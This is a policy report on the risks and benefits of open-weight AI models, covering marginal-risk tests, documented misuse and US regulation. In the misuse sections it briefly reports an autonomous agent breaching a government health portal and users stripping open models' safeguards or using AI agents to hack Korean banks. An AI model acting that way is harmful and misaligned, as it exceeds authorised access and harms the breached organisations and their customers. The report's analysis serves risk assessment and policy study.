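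1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. A lone fraudster works differently from a state agency.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. Fraudsters wrote convincing emails long before language models could.
3. List the existing defences. Email services filter suspicious messages whether a person or a model wrote them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences, such as more victims or more messages getting past the filters.
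5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, for instance by training better filters.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

Kapoor and colleagues scored seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged six of them incomplete. Only the studies of voice-cloning scams and child sexual abuse material covered every step at least partly. The studies of phishing, hacking, disinformation and biological weapons gave no evidence for the fourth step, the most important one. The hacking study, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, makes one of the most influential cases for keeping some models closed. Kapoor and colleagues said only that these studies couldn't show an increase in risk by themselves, not that they were wrong.

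Progress since then has been slow. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reported that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with the tools people already have.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the six steps aren't enough to decide whether to publish a model. The steps estimate harm without weighing it against the benefits, and they don't cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of yet.

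### How many hours does a release save?

In a hypothetical example, a harmful task takes someone 100 hours unaided, 40 hours with a search engine and closed models, and 30 hours with a new open-weight model that has no safeguards.

added help = time with existing tools − time with the new model = 40 − 30 = 10 hours

The release adds 10 hours of help, not 70, because the person could already save 60 hours without it.

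How much an open-weight model helps an attacker depends on what else the attacker can use. Someone whose requests the closed services refuse might need 70 hours with a search engine alone, and an open-weight model would save that person 40 hours. If closed providers tighten their safeguards, more attackers will be in this position, so an open-weight model can become more dangerous without changing.

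### Many small steps

Now suppose that developers accept any release that saves an attacker no more than 10 hours compared with the best tools already available.

| Release | Time the task takes | Saved compared with the previous best | Saved compared with the original 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Second | 20 hours | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| Third | 10 hours | 10 hours | 30 hours |

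Each release passes the marginal-risk test, but together they cut the task to a quarter of its original length. This is the main objection to judging releases by marginal risk, and OpenAI's researchers raised it about their own reasoning on gpt-oss. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls it a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends that companies or regulators first decide how much total risk they will tolerate. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available.

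A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that a developer can pass any such test by taking smaller steps, and that risk builds up faster when more developers do so. Its example is a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, which would not be excused by a second, equally careless laboratory. The comparison suits accidents better than misuse, because a second careless laboratory roughly doubles the danger, while a second open model with the same abilities as the first gives an attacker almost nothing new.

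Some closed developers' policies let them relax their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that these developers may misjudge the competitor's model, and that one careless release could lead many companies to lower their safeguards at once.

Once someone has published a model that exceeds a fixed limit on total risk, other developers prevent little misuse by withholding equally capable ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that fixed standards could also put developers at a disadvantage if their competitors are less careful. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable test for a developer that is catching up with others, but the first developer to publish at a new level of capability can't justify its release by citing an equally capable model that is already public.

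*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would reserve the most intensive testing for open-weight releases that outperform the best closed models. That threshold is too high. GLM-5.3 was behind the best closed models at hacking but ahead of every other open-weight model, so it gave people without access to closed models more hacking capability than they had before.

### Sexual imagery

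The evidence that open models have added to misuse is strongest for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop before these models existed, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used earlier techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.

Open image generators made it easier to create sexual images of a particular person. Kapoor and colleagues describe users fine-tuning a model to produce such images of someone and then sharing it, so that people with no expertise could make more. Many of these generators run on a phone or laptop, and users can easily bypass their safeguards, while the developer of a closed generator can at least enforce its rules. By early 2024 people had used open models to make vast numbers of these images, and there were several documented cases of harm to the victims.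 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be considerable and warned that generated child sexual abuse material could overwhelm the police who investigate it.

They thought it was too late to stop people using the general-purpose generators, but feasible to act against models tailored for abuse and the sites that distribute the images. For instance, one non-profit coordinates the removal of known images across several platforms, and San Francisco sued the owners of such sites. This approach works less well on encrypted or anonymous services.

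This record concerns image generators such as Stable Diffusion, so it provides little evidence about text models like Phi or Llama. It also illustrates the objection about small steps. A new open image generator no better than the existing ones would now add little harm, because earlier releases have already done most of the damage.

### Fraud

Criminals have used open models for fraud too, but it is much less clear that this has made fraud worse. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot that wrote persuasive phishing emails and was for sale on a criminal forum. Its seller said it was built on GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI. Two years later, the security company Cato Networks found newer versions that ran on Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral and on xAI's closed model Grok.

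Criminals were willing to pay for a chatbot that didn't refuse their requests, and some sellers found closed models good enough for the purpose. Neither fact shows that more people lost money to fraud. A fraudster also needs a list of targets, a way past the filters and a way to collect the payment, and a better-written email helps with only some of these.

Future fraud may depend more on the model. The security researcher Joshua Saxe plausibly predicts, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, that criminals will fine-tune open-weight models to run long scams, in which the fraudster befriends a victim over weeks before asking for money. Most of the work in such scams is conversation, so a model that could handle hundreds of victims at once would save a criminal far more work than one that drafts emails.

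### The South Korean breaches

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to automate the search for software flaws, and they judged the marginal risk in that area to be low. In autumn 2026, hackers broke into a series of South Korean banks and other financial companies. Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*, reports that regulators had counted 16 affected companies and about 100,000 exposed personal records by 14 October. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, describes the attacks as the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector.

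The American security company CrowdStrike traced attacks to a person who had used ARTEX, a free, open-source program for penetration testing, which means attacking a network to find its weaknesses. ARTEX relies on a separate model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, for its reasoning, according to *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (AsiaOne, 2026). In this case the main model was DeepSeek's v4.1-flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026).

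The attacker seems to have had little skill. In an interview for *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike answered "All of it" when asked what the AI had made possible. The tools found vulnerable websites and carried out SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. The tools got in through secondary systems, such as a service that let brokers check the progress of loans, rather than the core banking systems. Meyers also blamed the companies' "poor hygiene". Regulators had found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they had reviewed by 8 October.

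The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China called the breaches an "early warning" in a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. The case is good evidence that AI can let an unskilled person do skilled work, but much weaker evidence about open weights. According to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached the DeepSeek model through a reseller, and so would not have needed to download it. The attacker also used a closed model, Grok, and ARTEX works with others. SQL injection is decades old, and free tools that automate parts of hacking existed long before language models.

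How much the open-weight models added depends on whether closed models would have done the same work. If they would have, the open-weight models perhaps only made the attacks cheaper. If they would have refused, the idea might never have led to 16 investigations without DeepSeek and GLM. Published weights matter even to an attacker who never downloads them, because any company can host the model and decide for itself what to allow.

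After the breaches, ARTEX's developer said there would be no more public versions, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). This does not affect the copies people already have, which is also true when a developer stops releasing a model's weights.

### Abuse of closed models, and who records it

Attackers have used closed models in operations at least as ambitious as those involving open ones. Saxe cites two Anthropic reports from 2025. In one, a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and then demanded money from them. In the other, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack about 30 targets and broke into a few. Closed models can also cause unintended damage. Australia said that an autonomous OpenAI agent had breached a government health statistics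 portal in June 2026.

We know about the two Claude campaigns because Anthropic could see what its customers were doing, and closed developers increasingly publish reports of this kind. Nobody has to keep records of how an open-weight model is used, whether a hosting company or a private user runs it, so cases like these don't show that closed models are the bigger problem.

There is little doubt that the public record understates misuse of downloaded models relative to closed services. Take an example with invented rates, in which 100 attackers use a closed service and 100 use downloaded models. If the closed provider catches half of its attackers and investigators trace one in 20 of the others to a model, the public record would contain 50 cases from the closed service and five from downloaded models. CrowdStrike learned which models the South Korean attacker used only because the attacker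 had left files open on the internet, including session histories and a request for a CV that contained personal details.

The bias is weakest for sexual imagery, because the images circulate and victims can report them. With hacking, the evidence is usually a break-in that looks much the same whichever model was used. Casper and colleagues list tracing the real-world use of open-weight models as an unsolved problem in the field, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists tools for doing so as a priority.

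Logging also deters attackers from using closed models, which a comparison of capabilities leaves out. Saxe describes using a closed model for crime as "hiding in a panopticon", since the provider may later expose the attacker's methods, goals and targets. He argues that GLM-5.2 removed this deterrent in June 2026, because it was the first open-weight model widely regarded as able to carry out long tasks by itself, and a criminal could run it on eight chips in a warehouse. In the illustration with hours, an open model that saves no time could still add risk by making the work private. The South Korean attacker apparently trusted a reseller instead of running a model privately.

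None of this shows that hidden misuse is widespread. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) noted that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but cautioned against treating that as proof of safety. About six months later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that systematic data on harm was still lacking for most AI risks.

### What do uplift studies show about biology?

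For biology, there is no record of attacks to examine, so most of the evidence comes from uplift studies, which test whether people do better at a dangerous task with a model than without one. Kapoor and colleagues cite two from 2024 which found that language models didn't significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Meta's own study of Llama 3 found much the same. Kapoor and colleagues add that information may not be the main obstacle, in which case controls on later stages would do more good than controls on models.

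Those results were reassuring about the models of the time, but models have since become much better. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) revisits OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss from August 2025. One test covered troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which is the practical know-how that scientists learn in the lab and rarely write down. The larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

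These scores fit OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little. By a fixed standard, however, open-weight models as a group had come close to expert level on a test of skills that people used to think were hard enough to keep novices from causing harm. Both readings are correct, so conclusions about biological risk depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

Answering questions about a failed experiment is still easier than fixing one, and a written test can't show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory. But the early uplift studies are also out of date about what else an attacker could use. Since 2025, several developers have added safeguards to closed models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. An attacker refused by those models has more to gain from an equally capable open-weight model than in 2024, when closed models were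 less guarded. A useful uplift study today would compare three groups doing practical work: one with the internet, one with a guarded closed model, and one with a current open-weight model whose refusals have been removed.

### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

The case for open weights would be much stronger if they helped defenders more than attackers. In computer security, there are decent reasons to think they might. Defenders can search their own software for flaws before anyone else sees it, pay outsiders to report what they missed, and layer their protections so that a single flaw doesn't expose everything. They can also monitor their own systems for signs of an attack, which the attacker can't do. But attackers need only one flaw that works.

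Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that defenders would have the advantage, but they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. Saxe thinks policy undermined the first assumption in June 2026, when the American government shut off Anthropic's strongest model to everyone while GLM-5.2 was free to download. He wants AI companies and governments to get strong models to defenders faster, even if some attackers get them too. He says defenders had been fixing the bugs these models found far faster than attackers exploited new ones, though he gives no figures.

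Most of the measured benefit to defenders has come from closed models, including the more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's partners found. The best example of open weights helping defenders is Hugging Face, which used open models to analyse an attack in July after closed models refused. Such refusals are hard to avoid because an analyst and an attacker may ask the same question about the same code, and a provider can't easily tell them apart. A downloaded model is also useful on a network with no outside connection. South Korean banks have to separate their internal networks from the internet, and regulators are considering easing that rule so that banks can use AI for defence, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). In principle, a bank could run an open-weight model inside the separated network without waiting for the rule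 to change.

The South Korean case also shows why access to models isn't enough for defenders. Protection against SQL injection has been standard practice for many years, and the breached companies could have closed most of the gaps without AI. Meyers said that a company that tests its central banking system but not its employees' systems leaves those systems exposed. Open-weight models help attackers against every organisation that is slow to fix known weaknesses, but they help defenders only if their organisation acts on what the models find.

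Biological defence is slow even when defenders are diligent, because a vaccine, unlike a software fix, has to be designed, tested, manufactured and then given to people one by one. Even Operation Warp Speed, Amodei's example, took most of a year. AI models may speed up vaccine design, but they help much less with trials and manufacturing. Faster detection of outbreaks, stockpiles of protective equipment and checks on orders for dangerous DNA would help whether or not anyone publishes another model. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, known spending on resilience to AI risks, which would include such measures, is small compared with the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024.

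## Do open weights widen access and competition?

Supporters of open weights tolerate some extra misuse because they expect open release to let more people use and study AI, lower prices, and prevent a small group of companies from controlling the technology. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, since a free model could reach millions of people and still leave them all dependent on the company that made it.

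### Who downloads open models?

In 2025 the Hugging Face website grew to 13 million users and more than two million public models, close to double the year before, according to Hugging Face (2026). 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's summer figures, reports that 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters make up 83% of downloads, and those with more than 100 billion make up 1%.

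Downloads are a rough measure of use. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) explain that Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files. An automated test that fetches a small model each time a programmer changes the code can add many downloads, while a company that downloads a large model once and offers it to a million customers from its own servers adds only one. They therefore also looked at token counts from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, and found the same broad trends.

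### From Llama to Qwen

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models. Meta's Llama family had the most downloads in early 2025, but Alibaba's Qwen passed it that September. By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million downloads and Llama had 476.0 million. Llama's share of new derivatives (models adapted from existing ones) fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, when Qwen's share was 69%.

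In August 2026, Alibaba claimed an even higher figure of more than three billion downloads, but The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* points out that Hugging Face had counted 2.045 billion for the year so far. That was still far ahead of Google's 418 million and Meta's 227 million in the same count, as reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026).

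Qwen's lead in derivatives is smaller than the totals suggest. Hugging Face's *hf derivatives monthly* separates fine-tuned models from adapters, which are small sets of added weights that take little compute to train. The table combines Meta's two accounts and omits minor categories.

| Maker of the original | All derivatives | Fine-tuned models | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 134,553 | 28,908 | 94,320 |
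| Google | 74,703 | 32,433 | 38,865 |
| Meta | 52,934 | 33,112 | 14,849 |
| OpenAI | 16,596 | 12,304 | 3,592 |
| Microsoft | 16,501 | 10,815 | 4,029 |

Adapters make up 70% of Qwen's derivatives, so the total mixes substantial projects with ones that take an afternoon. Google and Meta are both slightly ahead of Qwen in fine-tuned models. However, Google's and Meta's figures probably include many derivatives of older models that can't hold a conversation, such as Google's BERT, so their lead doesn't mean that developers still prefer Gemma or Llama.

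American firms also do better among larger models. Six months after its release, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as the model ranked tenth in its size class at the same age. Small models make up most of Qwen's downloads.

Scientific papers are better evidence of use, because authors say which model they worked with. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 that had used language models for research between January 2023 and June 2026. The analysis focused mainly on papers that used only one family of models, since their authors had to choose. OpenAI's GPT models accounted for 80.9% of those papers in 2023 but only 44.2% in the first half of 2026, when almost exactly the same share used an open-weight family.

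| Family | Share of single-family papers, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Qwen | 22.0% |
| Llama | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% |
| Gemma | 1.9% |
| Mistral | 0.8% |
| gpt-oss | 0.7% |

Llama's share had peaked at 12.0% the year before. Dunivin warns against treating the overall rise as a shift to open science. Authors at Chinese institutions wrote about a quarter of the 2026 papers but accounted for 44% of the growth in open-weight use since 2023. After adjusting for date and field, he estimates that 37.1% of papers with Chinese affiliations used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Papers with Chinese affiliations were slightly less likely than those with no visible link to use other open-weight models.

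National loyalty may explain some of this, but access may too. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so a researcher in Shanghai has a much stronger reason to download a model than one in Stuttgart. Open weights widen access for people whom the closed providers won't serve.

### Research that needs the weights

Some research is impossible through a closed service. Interpretability researchers study how a model arrives at its answers by recording the values inside it as it runs, changing some of them and observing the effect on the output, which they can't do if they see only text. Testing whether safeguards survive fine-tuning also requires the weights. Rosati and colleagues could challenge the *Deep Ignorance* result on data filtering because the original team had published its models.

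Published weights also make ordinary experiments easier to repeat. Dunivin notes that researchers can archive a model, run it on their own machines and check it independently. If a provider changes or retires a closed model, nobody outside the company can rerun a study that used it. Repeating an experiment with open weights can also be quick and cheap. The developer Simon Willison read a paper which found that OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra could interpret another model's raw weights when they were written as text. A day later, Willison (2026) had one of the paper's examples working on his laptop with a Qwen model.

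Developers of closed models give some outsiders special access. The British and American government testers ran closed models with the external filters switched off, which gave them much of what a safety tester needs. But developers choose who gets this access, and they are unlikely to choose a doctoral student.

Research on how a model learns from its training data needs the data too. Ai2 (2026) publishes it, but most large firms don't.

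### Small budgets and private data

Two examples show people using AI models that they could not have rented. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The licence leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. In East Africa, farmers photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal.

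These examples show why people want models they can keep. They are less relevant to large technology firms, because a small specialist model doesn't have to be built on Llama or Gemma. The big firms' releases matter most to organisations that need a capable general model and cannot afford to train one. A ministry can fine-tune such a model on local records, on domestic hardware and under its own country's laws, without the records leaving the building. Much of this work is routine. Hugging Face reports that models with a few hundred million parameters are used for search, tagging and document processing, and any office computer can run a model of that size.

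Access is the best supported of the three claims, though it thins out as models get bigger and need hardware that few people own.

### What does an open model cost?

Hosting companies and model makers charge by the token, usually more for the text the model writes than for the text a customer sends. The table gives advertised prices per million output tokens. The prices for GLM-5.2 and Fable 5 come from 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese report on Hugging Face's autumn figures. The others come from 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, another Chinese news article.

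| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | open | $4.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | closed | $5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 (Anthropic) | closed | $25 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | closed | $50 |

Opus 4.6 is a fairer price comparison for GLM-5.2 than Fable 5 is. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks, but beat Fable 5 in one narrow test, designing a web page in a single attempt. Opus 4.6 costs nearly six times as much as GLM-5.2 per token of output, while the top and bottom rows, which supporters like to compare, differ by a factor of 11. Even the sixfold gap overstates the saving, since Opus 4.6 cost only about 2.5 times as much on the task that AISI priced for both. The bill also depends on the price of input and on how many tokens a model needs to finish the job.

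Open-weight models save much less money for buyers who need the best available performance than for those content with last winter's. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much. An open-weight model that scored two points below Fable 5 cost 30% as much as Fable 5.

Many companies now use both open and closed models. "Model routing" software sends hard problems to an expensive model and simple ones to a cheap model, often an open one. 龙 reports that in June 2026 open models handled nearly a third of the AI requests on Vercel, a hosting platform for web developers. The article also cites an estimate by the bank UBS that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way.

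It is harder to show that open weights have made closed models cheaper. Anthropic charged the same $25 for four successive versions of Opus, each better than the last, so customers got more for their money. Competition from open models may have contributed, but competition from OpenAI and Google, and cheaper ways of running models, would have too. Anthropic has also found customers for a model at twice the price. Open weights have probably lowered the cost of routine work but had little effect on what a company can charge for abilities nobody else offers.

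### Why free weights cost money to run

GLM-5.2 costs nothing to download, but someone has to pay for chips and electricity whenever it answers a question. For a company that runs the model itself, the cost per token depends on how busy it keeps the machine:

cost per million tokens = cost of the server per hour ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour

At 8 bits, GLM-5.2 needs a server with eight H200 chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the server costs $24 an hour. To match the advertised price of $4.40 per million tokens, a company has to produce about 5.5 million tokens an hour, or roughly 1,500 a second, around the clock. If the server can run at that speed but has work only a tenth of the time, each million tokens costs $44, close to the price of Fable 5. These figures exclude the cost of the engineers who maintain the server.

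A hosting company can run a large open model for less per request than a small user can, because it keeps the same machine busy with requests from many customers in different time zones. Most small users are therefore better off paying a host, unless their data has to stay in-house. Open weights let them choose among hosts, and competition between those hosts keeps the price of GLM-5.2 near the cost of running it, whereas only Anthropic and its partners can offer Fable 5.

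### The FTC's argument

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, supported the claim about power. Staff in its Office of Technology published a statement, *On Open-Weights Foundation Models*, on 10 July 2024. Two weeks later the commission's chair, Lina Khan, told start-up founders in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan at Y Combinator* that open-weights models could encourage new ideas, give customers more options and make it cheaper and easier to launch a company. She added that they could free start-ups from the "arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *FTC's Khan Backs Open AI Models in Bid to Avoid Monopolies* (2024).

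She was worried about lock-in. A start-up that builds its product on a closed model must accept the provider's prices, rules and retirement dates, and the provider may also launch a rival product. With an open-weight model, the start-up can change hosts without changing models. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, similarly says that a technology company shouldn't hand its core abilities to a black box it can't control. His company's business depends on open models, but the June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which cut customers off through no fault of their own, is a good example of the risk he describes.

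Khan also told the founders that building a foundation model takes a lot of money and resources. The strongest critics of the claim about power start from this point.

### Who owns the chips and the data?

Widder, Whittaker and West argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024) that people have applied ideas about openness from free software to a technology that works differently. A volunteer can improve open-source software with a laptop and some spare time, but a competitive AI model needs huge datasets, people to label and check them, specialised chips, and a way to reach customers. A few companies hold most of these, and publishing a model's weights doesn't transfer any of them. They think talk of openness can therefore distract from the industry's concentration and help large firms argue against regulation.

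In 2024 the NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, thought open weights were unlikely to change the market for advanced models substantially, because few organisations had enough computing power. Meta expected to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of that year, while leading universities had a few hundred each.

Later events fit this argument in some ways. In the first seven months of 2026, Nvidia and AMD published more new models on Hugging Face than any other American companies, with more than 200 each. Both make chips, and many of these models were versions tuned to run well on their own hardware.

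### Rivals who built on released weights

Competitors have in fact used released weights to get started. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, built its fine-tuning service, Tinker, entirely on other companies' open models, so it could win customers before training a model of its own. By July 2026 it had published its own model, Inkling, with 952 billion parameters.

Other American developers have relied on Chinese weights, a practice that has drawn a congressional inquiry. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that Americans released between January and July 2026 were derived from Chinese models. This count is weak evidence of vigorous competition because it includes copies that developers had only compressed, converted to another format or adapted to a particular chip. Nvidia, Thinking Machines and a smaller company, Arcee AI, were among the very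 few American organisations that trained a model of that size from scratch.

The history of downloads gives the reply more support. At the end of 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had up to 60% of downloads on Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models and found that this dominance had declined sharply. Independent developers gained much of the lost share, rising from 17% of downloads to 39%. They mostly compress, adapt and repackage other people's models, so they influence which versions ordinary users can run.

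But Longpre and colleagues saw signs that the market was consolidating again around DeepSeek and Qwen. The Chinese firm that develops Qwen was gaining dominance similar to what three American firms had lost. In February 2026 people downloaded Qwen models 153.6 million times, more than twice as often as those of the next eight major developers combined.

Open weights have spread control over models after release, because anyone can host a model, alter it or keep using it against the developer's wishes. They have done much less to spread the ability to build new models, so downstream users still depend on a handful of companies for the next one.

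### When Meta stopped releasing

After releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta published no major open-weight language model until Muse Glimmer in August 2026. For those 16 months, developers who had built on Llama had no open-weight successor from Meta to move to. Meta did produce a better model, Muse Spark, but did not release its weights.

Users kept the open models they already had. Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter chat version was still the most downloaded model of its size in May 2026, nearly two years after its release. A customer of a closed service couldn't count on a model staying available that long. But old models fall behind quickly. Hugging Face puts the average period of active interest in an open model at about six weeks, and finds that organisations which stop improving their models soon lose users to those that keep improving theirs.

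On OpenRouter, Llama's share of the tokens processed by open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, meaning no Llama model was still in the monthly top ten. Meta's pause can't be the main cause, because most of the fall came before anyone could have known about it. DeepSeek had released R1 in January, Llama 4 had disappointed people in April, and users could easily switch to better models. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls 2025 the end of Llama and describes Qwen replacing it as the default choice.

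The ease of that switch is the best evidence that open weights reduce dependence on one supplier. Teams that had fine-tuned Llama still had to repeat their training and testing, because an adapter trained for Llama doesn't work on Qwen. The switch was also possible only because other firms were still publishing their weights. If Alibaba and DeepSeek had kept theirs private in 2025, Llama's users would have had to choose between an ageing model and a closed service.

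Many of the same developers now depend on Alibaba, which already offers some of its largest models only through its own cloud. The Next Web reports that Alibaba wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models, and that the Chinese government has been considering limits on overseas access to the country's best ones. Developers could still use the Qwen models they had already downloaded, but such limits could cut off access to later ones. Developers outside China would then depend on whether Google, OpenAI, Nvidia or Meta still had a reason to publish models as good.

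## How has US policy on open weights changed since 2023?

American firms could publish a model's weights without the government's permission in 2023 and still can in December 2026, but federal officials' view of the practice has changed. The Biden administration considered whether to restrict open weights and decided to wait. The Trump administration set out to encourage them, and in 2026 it left them out of a scheme for testing the most capable models before release.

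### The 2023 order and the NTIA's answer

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, mainly sought advice on open weights. It said that publishing weights could greatly help innovation but also allowed people to remove a model's safeguards, and it gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and recommend a policy. In the meantime, companies had to report to the government on their safety tests and on how they protected the weights if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that Llama 3.1 405B did not reach.

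The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that ran the consultation, published its report a week after Meta released that model. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) covers models that could seriously help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and similar threats, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order had limited the term "dual-use foundation model" to models with at least tens of billions of parameters, which excluded the much smaller image generators responsible for the best-documented harm from open models, sexual images of real people.

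The NTIA chose to monitor open-weight models closely and prepare to act, rather than restrict their weights or promote them without conditions. Like Kapoor and colleagues, it considered marginal risk, meaning the risk these models add to that of existing technology. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. Restrictions would also certainly have burdened researchers and small companies, and developers abroad could have published similar models anyway.

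The monitoring was meant to work in three steps. The government would first collect evidence through research, audits and tests of both open and closed models. It would then compare the evidence with indicators chosen for each serious risk, such as how much a model helps a non-expert make a biological weapon. Each indicator would have a threshold, and officials would reconsider the policy if it was crossed. Finally, they would act, if necessary by restricting access to weights. The NTIA also thought the lag between closed and open-weight models would give officials early warning, because they could study a new ability in a closed model before it appeared in one that anyone can download.

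This was a sensible plan for a government that didn't know enough, but the NTIA left others to set the thresholds. Without thresholds, nobody can say whether the evidence since 2024 should have changed the policy. At least two of the things the NTIA wanted to watch have become more worrying. AISI estimates that open models now lag closed ones by less time in hacking, and several developers of closed models can't rule out that their models would help novices build biological weapons.

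### The Action Plan backs open models

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration released its AI Action Plan on 23 July. The entry *2025 AI Action Plan* in AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists support for open-source AI among the plan's aims, alongside national security assessments and biosecurity measures.

The plan gives the usual reasons for wanting more open models: independence from closed providers, control over private data and rigorous academic research. It adds the strategic argument that open models could become the world's standard in parts of business and research, so the leading ones should be American and "founded on American values".

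The July 2025 AI Action Plan left the choice between open and closed release to the developer, as the NTIA had. It recommended improving the financial market for computing power, so that start-ups and universities could buy it without the long contracts that cloud companies often demand. It also recommended expanding a national programme that gives researchers access to computing, models and data. The NTIA, which a year earlier had proposed monitoring open weights for danger, would now bring people together to get more small and medium-sized businesses using them.

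None of these recommendations involves testing an open model before release. Elsewhere, the plan tells CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, but it doesn't connect those evaluations to any decision about publishing weights. The plan also doesn't describe what might one day justify a restriction, as the NTIA had.

### A testing framework for closed models

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of the most capable models before release. According to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking and deciding which ones to treat as "covered frontier models". Participating developers could also help the government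 choose "trusted partners", who would get those models early and use them to protect critical infrastructure. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

Officials presented the finished framework to companies on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta attended, according to TechCentral.ie. All of them except Anthropic had published open-weight models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers a model only if it is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art", but the first condition excludes open-weight models, however capable they are. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), another clause provides that nothing in the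 framework restricts open models after their release.

A firm can also offer a model as a service first and publish it later. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model the day after the meeting and released its weights ten weeks later. The government could have reviewed the model in August, when it was closed, but the framework gave it no reason to do so again in October, when Meta gave up control of the model.

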